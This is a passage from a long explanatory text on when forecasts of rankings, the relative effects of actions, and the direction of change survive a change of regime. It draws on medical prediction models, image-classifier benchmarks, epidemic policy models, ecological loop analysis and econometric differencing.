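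Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on published studies of heart-disease models, using 1,170 checks of 342 models in new groups of patients. As the theory predicts, the change in AUC varied more for models that forecast future illness than for models that diagnose present illness, with about eight times the variance. But only 16 of the checks were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no comparable measure of calibration. Real diagnostic models also mix causes of a disease, such as age, with effects, such as fever. In reviews of medical tests, sensitivity and specificity do vary with how common the disease is.

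A simulation gives clearer support for the calibration half of the theory. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,737 people to build an artificial population in which they controlled the causes of cognitive impairment. When they lowered the average age from 73 to 35, the average calibration error grew by about one percentage point for a simple model that used only causes, and by 30 points for a model that used only consequences, such as brain volumes and memory test scores. Changes in the AUC were small and followed no consistent pattern. Because Fehr and colleagues generated the data from their own causal diagram, the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

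In the two hospital studies, the models' AUCs held up better than their calibration, roughly the opposite of what the theory might suggest for models that forecast future events. But van Amsterdam's proof that calibration survives covers only models that were perfectly calibrated to begin with, and neither of these was. The proof also requires that every kind of patient in the new place was already present in the old one. That condition matters a great deal for unprecedented regimes, which may contain kinds of case that nobody has seen.

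For the same reason, good results from a second location can be misleading. If a model's calibration and AUC both stay the same, the two locations were probably too similar to test the model much. Van Amsterdam considers it better evidence of robustness when the measure that should stay the same, given the causal structure, does so while the other changes.

### Rankings of image classifiers

Forecasters also rank whole systems, as when they expect the program with the best test score to do best in use. The longest record of such rankings comes from image recognition. During the 2010s, much of the field kept comparing programs on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This raised the worry that the leading programs had become good at those images and little else.

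To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure and collected 10,000 new test images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The model that had been first came third and the one that had been fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet, the network that began the boom in 2012, came 64th both times. A straight line described the relation between the scores well:

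new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

This is an increasing function, so it preserves order. It also nearly preserves the size of gaps, since a ten-point lead on the old images became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. When Recht and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the order again held well, but the multiplier was 1.69, so a forecaster who expected leads to stay the same size would have been badly wrong.

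The new ImageNet images came from the same website, showed the same classes and went through the same kind of human labelling, so this was a mild change of regime. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a much larger change. They assembled 1,000 classes different from ImageNet's, with 1,000 images each, choosing pictures from the web by their captions without any human labelling. They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on the new images, giving each the same tuning budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

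Only the models' order carried over well to both tests. On the recreated ImageNet test, the best original model's lead over AlexNet stayed at 26 to 28 points, while the ratio of their accuracies rose from 1.47 to 1.64. On ImageNot, the accuracy ratio between the best design and AlexNet stayed near 1.5, but the lead shrank from about 28 points to 20. The first change was close to subtracting a constant from every score and the second was close to multiplying every score by a constant, but nobody could have known in advance which kind of change a test would produce.

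In ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new images and found that the better designs stayed better. This doesn't show whether a system that has already been trained will keep its rank when conditions change, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know. Each of the nine designs was also famous for marking a notable advance, which makes their order easier to preserve than that of nine close rivals.

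*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a test score as a measurement that supports wider conclusions only if further conditions hold. To extend a score from one test to others, performance must be similar across the relevant tasks and data, and the score must be informative about other measures of success. Freiesleben and Zezulka judge that ImageNet fails this standard for absolute accuracy but largely meets it for rankings. The standard is hard to apply in a new regime, because showing that performance is similar across the relevant conditions requires results from those conditions.

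The evidence is also more mixed than this judgement suggests. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues as showing that models kept almost exactly the same ranking on other image collections. Salaudeen and Hardt describe the same study as finding a strong correlation but no clean replication of the rankings on some smaller and older collections. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite and wildlife-camera pictures. On several of the tasks, models that were more accurate on ImageNet did not consistently do better.

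### A ranking that carried over to one target and not another

A medical study from July 2026, Hanson and Jha's *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, shows how little warning a forecaster may get. Patients can swallow a capsule with a camera that films their intestines, and doctors would like software to find bleeding, ulcers and other abnormalities in the thousands of frames. Hanson and Jha trained 11 image models on recordings from a Norwegian hospital, then tested them without further changes on a German collection called Galar and on images from a hospital in Delhi.

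A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The Norwegian ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the German one but only 0.19 with the Delhi one. The German and Delhi rankings also agreed weakly, at 0.26.

| Model | Rank in Norway | Rank in Germany | Rank in Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 9 | 1 |
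| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 2 | 4 |

A hospital that chose Swin-B from the Norwegian results would have done well in Germany but missed four better models in Delhi, and the German results would have given it no reason to expect this. Hanson and Jha conclude that a good result on one outside collection is not a reliable guide to the next.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The researchers had split the Norwegian recordings into two halves, trained on each half and tested on the other, and the two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. With 11 models, the difference between 0.57 and 0.19 could be due to chance. But a ranking this unstable within the Norwegian data is little help in forecasting rankings elsewhere. In a further experiment, Hanson and Jha trained 11 other configurations on the collection that includes the Delhi images, and the rankings in Delhi and Germany again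 did not agree, with a correlation of −0.21.

### When to expect an order to hold

The ImageNet rankings were much more stable than the capsule rankings, partly because the gaps between models were wider. AlexNet was about 18 points behind the next model in Recht and colleagues' published selection, so no plausible error in a single model could have moved it up. In the Norwegian capsule results, three models scored between 0.2425 and 0.2440 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hanson and Jha retrained two other models with different random starting points, the scores typically varied by about 0.009, several times the distance between those three. A forecaster can measure this variation before any outcomes arrive, but it gives only a minimum for the gap needed to trust a ranking, because retraining cannot reveal errors that appear only in the new regime.

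Rankings of language software have shown the same weakness when the programs' scores are close. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) studied 125 programs that answer questions about a passage of text, nearly all with similar scores. They sorted the test questions into ten groups by difficulty, and in seven of the groups the ranking of the programs changed by more than chance would explain. When they sorted the questions by how much human annotators disagreed about the answers, the ranking changed by more than chance would explain in nine groups. The scores were even less stable than the rankings.

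The items being ranked also need to respond similarly to whatever changes. Kovatchev and Lease compared two programs with the same overall score of 90, one of which did better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. Any change in difficulty would put one of them ahead, but the overall scores don't show which. Systems that work in the same way tend to get similar scores, so it can be hard to find ones that respond similarly but have wide gaps between their scores. The ImageNet models met both conditions because most were neural networks trained on the same images, and a decade of progress separated the worst from the best.

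The last condition is that no item has adapted to the old regime much more than the others. If a developer tunes one program to a particular test, that program gains an advantage over its rivals that will disappear elsewhere. Recht and colleagues checked for this in ImageNet. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had inflated scores, they should have lost the most accuracy on new images. The newer and more accurate models lost slightly less, so tuning was unlikely to have caused the overall drop in accuracy. This check needs only new cases from the old regime, which are usually much easier to get than outcomes from the new one.

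Patients, or doctors acting for them, can also adapt to forecasts. If a hospital gives extra care to the patients with the highest forecast risk of death, some who would have died will survive. The AUC will then fall even if the original ranking was correct, because people acted on it.

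## Predicting which action works better and which way an effect goes

Officials choosing between measures in an epidemic need to know which one will prevent more illness, even if nobody can say how many people will fall ill. The claim that one measure will work better than another is an ordering claim, but it is harder to check than a ranking of patients or image classifiers because nobody observes the outcome of the rejected option. A town that closes its workplaces can't also see what would have happened if it had left them open.

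### Four policies for one county

In the spring of 2020, many American counties were deciding when to reopen their workplaces. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 research groups to compare four reopening policies for an imaginary county of 100,000 people. The county had recorded 180 cases of COVID-19 and six deaths by 15 May, and its schools would stay closed throughout. The groups used 17 models to project the epidemic to 15 November if nonessential workplaces reopened at once, two weeks after cases peaked, when new cases fell below 5% of the peak, or not at all. For each policy, they gave probability distributions for infections, deaths, the peak number of hospital patients and other outcomes. Shea and colleagues then averaged these distributions, weighting each group equally.

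| Policy | Median infections over six months | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% fewer | 96 |
| Reopen at 5% of the peak | 66% fewer | 129 |
| Stay closed | 8,527 (82% fewer) | 184 |

Projected infections after immediate reopening varied widely across models, but this policy led to the most infections in every model. The ranking of the other policies was also largely the same across models, though it differed in some cases, such as for the chance of a new outbreak. The averaged projections ranked the policies in the same order for infections, deaths, peak hospital patients and the chance of a new outbreak.

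Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings, because so little was known at the time about how well each measure worked. Part of the consistency probably came from the choice of policies, which differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed. In most epidemic models, closing workplaces reduces infections by reducing contact between people, so even models with very different numbers will usually show that a longer closure prevents more infections over six months. The rankings might have been less consistent if the choice had been between closing workplaces and closing schools.

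The ranking also left out information that officials would need. Staying closed was best for health but meant the most days closed, so officials would need to know the size of the health benefit to decide whether it justified the extra days closed. The order of the medians could also hide differences in risk. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak had similar medians for peak hospital patients, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% for the first and 34% for the second.

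Shea and colleagues compared one set of projections with real outcomes in 84 counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until mid-November. These counties reported a median of 48 deaths, and the middle half reported between 27 and 71. The averaged projection for staying closed had a median of 73 deaths and a middle half from 12 to 228. The projection was therefore about right, but its range was so wide that many other outcomes would also have fitted it.

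This comparison tested the level forecast for one policy, but not the ranking of the policies. Testing the ranking would require similar counties that had followed the other policies, and Shea and colleagues included none. The results would also be hard to interpret, because counties that reopened early probably differed in other ways, such as having fewer cases to begin with.

Shea and colleagues chose not to ask how the outcomes of different policies were linked within each model, because some models could not start every policy from identical conditions. Their projections therefore show that one policy has a lower median than another, but not how often the first policy would do better in the same epidemic.

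The exercise also showed how much apparent disagreement can come from wording. In the first round, the groups gave very different numbers of closed days for the policy of staying closed. This should have required only counting days on a calendar, but the groups had started from different dates. After a discussion that kept each group's results anonymous, they all gave the same number.

### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

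An earlier study of Ebola compared more varied actions, and its ranking of them is less certain. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, rebuilt 37 published models of the 2014 outbreak in West Africa and started each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases. They then used every model to compare five actions, assuming each would change its target by 30%. People can catch Ebola from the bodies of people who died of it, so two of the actions were making funerals safer and reducing the share of patients who die.

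| Action | Models in which it prevented the most cases |
|---|---|
| Reduce transmission at funerals | 22 |
| Reduce transmission in the community | 10 |
| Reduce the share of patients who die | 3 |
| Reduce transmission in hospitals | 2 |
| Admit more patients to hospital | 0 |

Funeral measures were among the two best actions in 29 models, and community measures were in 33. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' recommendations were broadly consistent even though their projected case numbers were not.

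The 22 models that favoured funeral measures are weaker evidence than they seem. Seventeen of the 37 models had no separate stage for hospitals or funerals, only a single overall transmission rate. To apply a funeral measure to these models, Li and colleagues had to assume what share of transmission, P, took place at funerals, and they used the average from the eight models that included both stages. A 30% cut in funeral transmission then multiplied the overall rate by 1 − 0.3P. They handled the other actions similarly. Because all 17 models used the same averaged figures, they were bound to rank the actions alike, apart from random variation. All 17 put funeral measures first, but their agreement counts as a single piece of evidence.

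Of the other 20 models, ten ranked community measures first and five ranked funeral measures first. Six of the eight models with both stages favoured community measures. Li and colleagues acknowledged that how they filled in the missing stages may have made the comparison less fair.

They also calculated how much it would help to know which model was right. Suppose that three equally credible models project these numbers of cases:

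| | Funeral measures | Community measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 120 |
| Model 2 | 100 | 120 |
| Model 3 | 900 | 800 |
| Average | 367 | 347 |

For officials who don't know which model is right, community measures give the lowest average, 347 cases. If they knew the right model before choosing, they would use funeral measures under models 1 and 2 and community measures under model 3, and the average would be 333 cases. Knowing the right model would therefore reduce the average by only about 13 cases, even though the models' projections differ by hundreds. If funeral measures were best in all three models, knowing which model was right would not reduce cases at all, however much the projections differed.

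For the real models, knowing which one was right would have reduced the expected number of cases by 11%. Knowing only the right structure, meaning which stages to include, would have reduced it by 9%, and knowing only whether the outbreak would be small or large would have reduced it by about 1%. The public debate had focused on the wide range of projected cases, but that range mattered little for choosing between these actions.

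The three-model example also shows that the winner can depend on how officials combine the models. Funeral measures win a vote by two to one, but community measures have the better average. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) found the same conflict in the 37 Ebola models. Funeral measures won under all four voting systems, while the average projection favoured community measures. Voting doesn't require assuming that a "case" means the same thing in every model, but it gives each model one vote, so the 17 simplest models get 17 of the 37 votes.

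A second example was a hypothetical outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock. Voting and averaging gave the same result, but the best action depended on the aim. Vaccinating animals within 10 kilometres of infected farms was best for keeping down the number of animals killed, while killing all animals within 3 kilometres was best for ending the outbreak quickly.

Rankings of actions also depend on how thoroughly people carry them out. When Li and colleagues raised the effect of community measures from 30% to 50% and left the other actions at 30%, community measures became the best action in 32 of the 37 models. A later study, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019), added costs. It grouped the actions into three sets and tried 27 combinations of assumptions about how much each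 set would achieve for a given amount of money. With a small budget, the best choice was usually whichever set was cheap, and learning about costs reduced cases by 11%, compared with 10% for learning which model was right. With a large budget, learning about costs reduced cases by 5% and learning which model was right reduced them by 53%. A claim that funeral measures work better than community measures is therefore incomplete without the amount of each, the budget and the aim.

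### What agreement among models proves

These studies didn't compare the Ebola or reopening rankings with real outcomes, so the case for the rankings rests mainly on agreement among models. The argument is that if models with different equations and assumptions give the same ranking, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Shea and colleagues' 17 models were quite varied. They included ten that moved groups of people between stages such as "susceptible" and "infected", five that simulated individuals, and one neural network. The researchers looked for an assumption that would change which policy was best and found no obvious one.

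In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that when today's climate models agree on an interesting claim about the future, scientists cannot infer from the agreement that the claim is likely to be true, or that they should be significantly more confident in it. One reason is that the models can share errors, since they leave out some of the same processes and rely on some of the same doubtful simplifications.

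Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement between models can be evidence even when the models have a lot in common. Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of ranking action A above action B if A is better, and a 0.4 probability if B is better. A result that ranks A first is twice as likely if A is better, so a forecaster who began with even odds and sees it should now be 67% confident in A. If three such models make unrelated errors and all rank A first, that result is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely if A is better, which raises the forecaster's confidence to 89%. If the three models are copies of one another, the second and third add no evidence, and confidence stays at 67%.

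The general formula that Dethier uses is

combined support = (S₁ / S₂) × product of the support from each model.

Here S₁ is the chance that all the models favour A if A is better, divided by what that chance would be if their errors were unrelated. S₂ is the same ratio if B is better. For the three copies, S₁ is 0.8/0.8³ = 1.56 and S₂ is 0.4/0.4³ = 6.25, so S₁/S₂ is 0.25 and the combined support for A is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Shared errors reduce the support from 8 to 2, but the evidence still favours A.

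This reply works best for questions whose possible answers exclude one another. If every model projects a warming of 2 to 4 degrees from a doubling of carbon dioxide, that supports a range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees over any value outside it. But it gives little help in choosing between 1.5 to 4.5 and 2 to 5, because both ranges contain all the projections. Dethier thinks most questions now at the forefront of climate science have overlapping answers like these. Questions about order and direction usually have answers that exclude one another, since A and B can't each be better than the other. Agreement among models may therefore be more useful for comparisons than for narrowing the estimate of a level.

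Dethier's argument also requires each model to be more likely to favour A when A is better than when it isn't. He considers this a very weak requirement, partly because scientists check climate models so thoroughly against present-day data. In a new regime, however, those checks cover the old conditions, and a shared assumption can determine the models' answer whatever the truth is. The 17 simplest Ebola models would have favoured funeral measures even if community measures were better, because the borrowed figures had already determined the ranking. Since these models would favour funeral measures either way, their agreement provides no support for that ranking, and adding more such models would not help.

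Agreement between models is therefore most useful when they differ on the assumption in doubt. Probert and colleagues note that modellers adapted several early COVID-19 models from influenza models, although children later proved to spread the two diseases very differently. Suppose 20 models had all treated children as they would for influenza, and all ranked closing schools above closing workplaces. Their agreement would not have shown whether the ranking depended on that assumption. Adding one model with a different assumption about children would have been more informative than adding another 20 of the same kind.

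A forecaster can apply this test before any outcomes are known, by listing the doubtful assumptions and checking whether the models vary in each. The Ebola models varied in which stages they included, and the ranking changed with the stages, so the agreement failed the test. The reopening models passed it for many features, but they all used the same description of the county and assumed that schools were closed. If a long closure had led people to meet more in one another's homes, for example, any model that left this out would have overstated the benefit of staying closed.

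### When the causes fix the direction

Sometimes the direction of an effect follows from what causes what, so there is no need to check whether most models agree. In Probert and colleagues' results, neither funeral measures nor community measures did worse than taking no action in any of the 37 Ebola models. Each reduces one source of infection and increases none. By contrast, admitting more patients to hospital ranked last in eight models, below taking no action, probably because it has two opposing effects. It removes infectious people from the community but brings them into contact with hospital staff and visitors, so total infections can rise if the disease spreads more easily in hospitals.

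Economists use the same kind of reasoning about supply and demand. Suppose that at a price P, buyers want a − bP kilograms of coffee and sellers offer c + dP, where b and d are positive. The market settles where the two amounts are equal, so

price = (a − c) / (b + d)

quantity = (ad + bc) / (b + d).

If coffee becomes more popular, a rises. The price rises by the increase in a divided by b + d, and the quantity rises by d times that amount. Both changes are positive whenever b and d are positive, so an economist can predict that price and quantity will rise without knowing either slope.

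Now suppose a good harvest also increases supply, so c rises. The quantity must rise, because both changes increase it. But the price changes by the increase in a minus the increase in c, all divided by b + d, so its direction depends on which increase is larger. With a = 100, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 3, the price is 20 and the quantity is 60. If demand rises by 10, the price rises to 22 and the quantity to 66. If supply then rises by 20, the price falls to 18, below its starting level, and the quantity rises to 74.

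The argument still requires that buyers want less and sellers offer more at a higher price, and that the price is free to move. If the new regime includes a legal limit on the price, higher demand may lead to empty shelves instead.

This kind of reasoning also works when the lines are curved. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives conditions under which a person's or firm's best choice must move in a particular direction. In the simplest case, someone chooses an amount x, and then some condition t rises. The best x will not fall if every increase in x that was worthwhile at the lower t is still worthwhile at the higher one. This property is called single crossing. For example, if hiring a tenth baker is profitable when a loaf sells for $3, it is also profitable at $4, because the extra loaves bring in more money. A higher bread price therefore gives a bakery no reason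 to employ fewer bakers.

Milgrom and Shannon's condition depends only on how the options rank, so it holds under any increasing transformation of the payoffs and needs only an ordinal scale. When someone makes several choices at once, there is a further condition, roughly that doing more of one thing must not make doing more of another less worthwhile. This condition fails if the bakery can also buy a machine that replaces bakers, and a higher price of bread could then lead it to buy the machine and employ fewer people.

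### Following effects through a network

Ecologists often have to predict effects that spread through many species. They usually know which species eat or compete with which, but rarely how strongly. In the 1970s Richard Levins developed loop analysis, which uses only the signs of these links. A link is positive if more of one species makes another's population grow faster, and negative if it makes that population grow more slowly. The method predicts whether each species will end up more or less common after a lasting change to one of them.

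Suppose that fertiliser keeps washing into a pond and makes the algae grow faster. Water fleas eat the algae, and small fish eat both the algae and the water fleas. The water fleas have more food, but they also face more fish. If each species limits its own growth with a strength of 1, the final change in the number of water fleas has the same sign as

r − us,

where r is how strongly the algae feed the water fleas, u is how strongly they feed the fish, and s is how strongly the fish reduce the water fleas. With r = 0.6, u = 0.4 and s = 0.5, this is 0.4, so the water fleas increase. With r = 0.2, u = 0.9 and s = 0.8, it is −0.52, so they decrease. The signs of the links are the same in both cases. If the fish did not eat algae, u would be zero, and the water fleas would increase whatever the other strengths were.

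In larger networks, each response is a sum of many such products, some positive and some negative. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, proposed counting them. Their weight for a prediction is

W = |number of positive products − number of negative products| / total number of products.

If all the products have the same sign, W is 1 and the direction is certain, provided the network is right. If half are positive and half negative, as with the water fleas, W is 0 and the direction can't be predicted from the signs alone. In one published model of plankton, a response with six positive products and one negative had a weight of 5/7, or 0.71, while another with two of one sign and one of the other had a weight of 0.33.

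Dambacher and colleagues tested how reliable these weights were on 18 networks, half with five variables and half with ten. They assigned random strengths to each network's links thousands of times, with the strongest possible link 100 times as strong as the weakest. They kept only the sets of strengths that gave the network a stable balance, and compared each calculated response with the direction predicted from the signs. When W was above 0.5, the predicted direction was generally right more than 90% of the time. Below 0.5, accuracy fell quickly. The counts predicted the size of a response much less well, and the researchers advised against relying on them for that.

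The simulation shows that some directions can be predicted without knowing the strengths of the links. But the random versions of each network had the same links as the original, so the simulation could not show what happens when ecologists leave out a link or give one the wrong sign.

### Why opposing feedbacks destroy the prediction

In some networks, the products can never cancel. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, showed how to recognise one large class of them. A network belongs to this class if it has a stable balance, each species limits its own growth, and the signs of the links around every closed loop of two or more species multiply to a positive. The signs of the links then determine the direction of every response, so forecasters don't need to know the links' strengths.

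The simplest example is a set of species that all help one another, such as plants and the insects that pollinate them. A lasting boost to one never reduces another. Two plants that compete for light also qualify, because the loop between them contains two negative links, whose product is positive. A boost to one plant makes it more common and its rival less common. In general, such a network divides into two groups, with only positive links within each group and only negative links between them. A boost to any species can increase only species in its own group and reduce only species in the other.

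Adding a third plant that competes with both others breaks the rule, because a loop through all three contains three negative links. A boost to the first plant now harms the third directly but also helps it by holding back the second, and which effect is larger depends on the strengths of the links. A predator and its prey also form a negative loop, since the prey help the predator and the predator harms the prey. Food webs contain many such pairs, so the rule rarely applies to them. Some predictions still hold whatever the strengths. For example, if one predator and one prey each limit their own growth, extra food for the prey makes both more common.

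The problem grows quickly with the size of the network. If every species affects every other, each response is a sum of 24 products in a network of five species and 362,880 in a network of ten. When many of these products are positive and many are negative, the sign of the total depends on interaction strengths that nobody has measured. Dambacher and colleagues calculated the weights for a food web from Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island. All were below 0.31, and the average was 0.10. In a food web from an abandoned field, only four of the 36 weights were above zero.

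*Predicting the sign of trophic effects* (Fábián, 2021) compared loop analysis with a detailed simulation of a river food web in Borneo. Most of the weights were below 0.5, and loop analysis performed as poorly as such weights would suggest. On average, the two methods agreed less than half the time on whether a group of species would increase, decrease or stay the same. Random guessing among the three answers would give agreement about a third of the time. Because the study compared two models, it doesn't show which was closer to the real river.

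Rough knowledge of how strong the links are can be enough to predict the direction of some effects. Giordano and Altafini describe a test for cases where ecologists can give a range for each link's strength. The test involves calculating the response at every combination of the ranges' endpoints. If the direction is the same each time, it is also the same for every combination in between. This is similar to accepting a comparison only if it holds under every probability distribution in a set. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain link, so 20 such links require about a million calculations.

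Predictions from causal structure are useful in a new regime because they can hold even when the strengths of the links change a lot, and forecasters often know least about those strengths. But they require the links themselves to stay the same. If the fish in the pond had eaten only water fleas and then began to eat algae too, a prediction that had been certain would depend on the strengths of the links. The method also predicts only the level each species reaches once the pond has settled. The water fleas might increase for weeks on the extra algae before the fish become common enough to reduce them below their old level.

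## Predicting whether a quantity will rise or fall next

Forecasts of whether a quantity will rise or fall next are often little better than chance, and after a change of regime a model can go on predicting the wrong direction for a long time. These forecasts can seem the safest kind because the forecaster knows the present value, has only two answers to choose from and doesn't need to look far ahead. They can also soon be checked, unlike forecasts of an action's effect, which depends on what would have happened without the action.

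### How far ahead to look

Suppose a quantity rises by an average of m per period, with random noise that follows a bell curve of spread s. If the noise in one period is unrelated to the noise in the next, the total change over h periods has an average of mh and a spread of s√h. The chance of a rise over h periods is therefore

Φ(mh / (s√h)) = Φ(m√h / s),

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. With m = 1 and s = 2, this is 0.69 for one period, 0.84 for four and 0.98 for sixteen. The direction becomes easier to predict further ahead because the drift accumulates faster than the noise. The amount becomes harder to predict, since its spread grows from 2 to 8.

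A random walk is a series whose changes are pure noise. If it has no drift, the chance of a rise is 0.5 at every horizon. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, points out that the level of a random walk is highly predictable but its changes are not. Exchange rates behave roughly like this. Tomorrow's rate will probably be close to today's, so today's rate is a good forecast of the level, but it doesn't help predict whether the rate will rise or fall.

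A longer horizon also gives the regime more time to change. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a break in each period, and that after a break the direction of the total change is a coin toss. The chance of getting through h periods without a break is 0.95^h, so the chance that a forecast of a rise is right becomes

0.95^h × Φ(m√h / s) + (1 − 0.95^h) × 0.5.

| Chance of a break per period | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 6 | h = 10 | h = 16 |
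|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best horizon is six periods if the chance of a break is 5% and ten if it is 2%. Forecasters entering a new regime rarely know how often breaks will occur, so they can't find the best horizon exactly, but they have little reason to assume it is the shortest.

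The calculation underestimates accuracy when a break comes late, because a break in the fifteenth of sixteen periods would leave most of the earlier rise in place. It overestimates accuracy when a forecaster keeps using the old model after a break, because those forecasts can be much worse than a coin toss.

### When the average moves

In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of forecasting to explain why elaborate economic models so often forecast less accurately than very simple rules. They attributed this mainly to location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level around which a quantity moves. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) applies the theory to models in which a quantity tends to return to its normal level after a disturbance, a group that includes most econometric models.

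Consider a series that closes half the gap to its mean in each period, apart from noise. Its mean has long been 10, and the forecaster's model is

next change = 0.5 × (10 − current value).

Now suppose the mean moves to 20 and the series rises from 10 to 15. Before noise, its next change will be half the remaining gap, or +2.5. The old model still uses a mean of 10, so it predicts a change of −2.5. If the noise has a spread of 2, the series will rise from 15 about 89% of the time, so the model will predict the right direction only about 11% of the time.

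Waiting doesn't help, because the model predicts a larger fall the closer the series gets to its new mean. A forecaster who instead repeated the last change would predict +5, which has the right sign but is twice the right size.

The old model predicts the next change less accurately than later ones. From 15, it predicts changes of −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625 over the next three periods, while the true changes, ignoring noise, are +2.5, +1.25 and +0.625. The error in the predicted change shrinks from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, but the error in the predicted level grows from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75. Hendry derives the same pattern for the whole class of models, although he notes that noise makes the more distant forecasts less precise.

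### What differencing removes and what it costs

The simple rule gets the sign right because the last change already reflects the new mean. Let a be the share of the gap that the series closes each period, μ the new mean, x the series and e the noise. Once the mean has moved,

next change = a(μ − x now) + e next

last change = a(μ − x before) + e now.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ:

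next change − last change = −a(x now − x before) + e next − e now.

The difference between x now and x before is the last change, so

next change = (1 − a) × last change + e next − e now.

This is the differenced model. The forecaster needs to know how quickly the series adjusts but not the level it is moving toward. With a = 0.5 and a last change of 5, the forecast change is +2.5, which is exactly right.

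| Current value | True next change (without noise) | Old model | Repeat the last change | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 17.5 | +1.25 | −3.75 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| 18.75 | +0.63 | −4.38 | +1.25 | +0.63 |

None of the methods predicts the first jump. Differencing only helps a forecaster recover from a shift that has already happened.

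Differencing adds noise. A model with the correct mean has an error of e next, with variance s². The differenced model's error is e next − e now, which has variance 2s², so its spread is 41% larger. If the mean has moved by D, the old model's average squared error is (aD)² + s². Differencing therefore gives more accurate forecasts when aD is larger than s. In the example, aD is 5, so differencing is more accurate when the noise has a spread below 5.

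Differencing can also make forecasts of direction worse when no shift has occurred. In a series that keeps returning to a fixed mean, a rise is more often followed by a fall than by another rise, but the differenced model always predicts that the next change will have the same direction as the last. If a is 0.5 and the noise is normally distributed, it is right only 42% of the time, compared with 67% for the original model. A forecaster who uses differencing to guard against a shift therefore predicts direction worse than chance until one occurs.

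### Money, growth and unemployment in Britain

Hendry's main example is how much money people in Britain held in cash and current accounts. People tend to hold less of it when other assets pay more interest. A 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, which made holding money much cheaper. Hendry compared two models over 20 quarters from 1984 to 1989. One used only the interest rate on other assets, and the other subtracted the new interest on current accounts from that rate.

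| Method | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on other assets only | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| The same model, differenced | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Corrected interest rate | 0.06% | 1.14% |
| The same model, differenced | 0.05% | 1.79% |
| Repeat the last change | Below 0.001% | 2.25% |

The first model predicted a large fall in money holdings during the largest sustained rise on record. Before the law changed, current accounts paid no interest, so the two models were identical and past data could not have shown which was better. Differencing removed most of the error caused by choosing the wrong model, but it raised the right model's typical error by about half. The models used each quarter's actual interest rates and inflation, which a real forecaster would not have had in advance.

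Forecasts of British growth during the 2008–09 recession followed a similar pattern. Over the 14 quarters from the start of 2008, a model that predicted annual growth from its past values had a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.1 points too high on average. Adding each quarter's error to the next forecast, which has much the same effect as differencing, cut the typical error to 1.0 points and almost removed the upward bias. Differencing a model that also used inflation and interest rates cut its typical error from 2.0 to 1.1 points.

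For unemployment, by contrast, differencing made the forecasts worse. Between 2009 and 2014, it raised an ordinary model's typical error from 0.9 percentage points to 1.1. Output had fallen by 6%, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5% to about 8%. In the early 1990s, unemployment had risen from 7% to 10% when output fell by just 2%. In the model, unemployment depends on the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. Both fell in the recession, so the gap changed little. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when average unemployment did shift, methods that adapt quickly did better than the ordinary models.

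These scores measure the size of errors, not how often each method got the direction right. They also cover few forecasts, only six for unemployment. But they suggest that a forecaster needs a view on whether the average has moved to choose between an ordinary and a differenced model.

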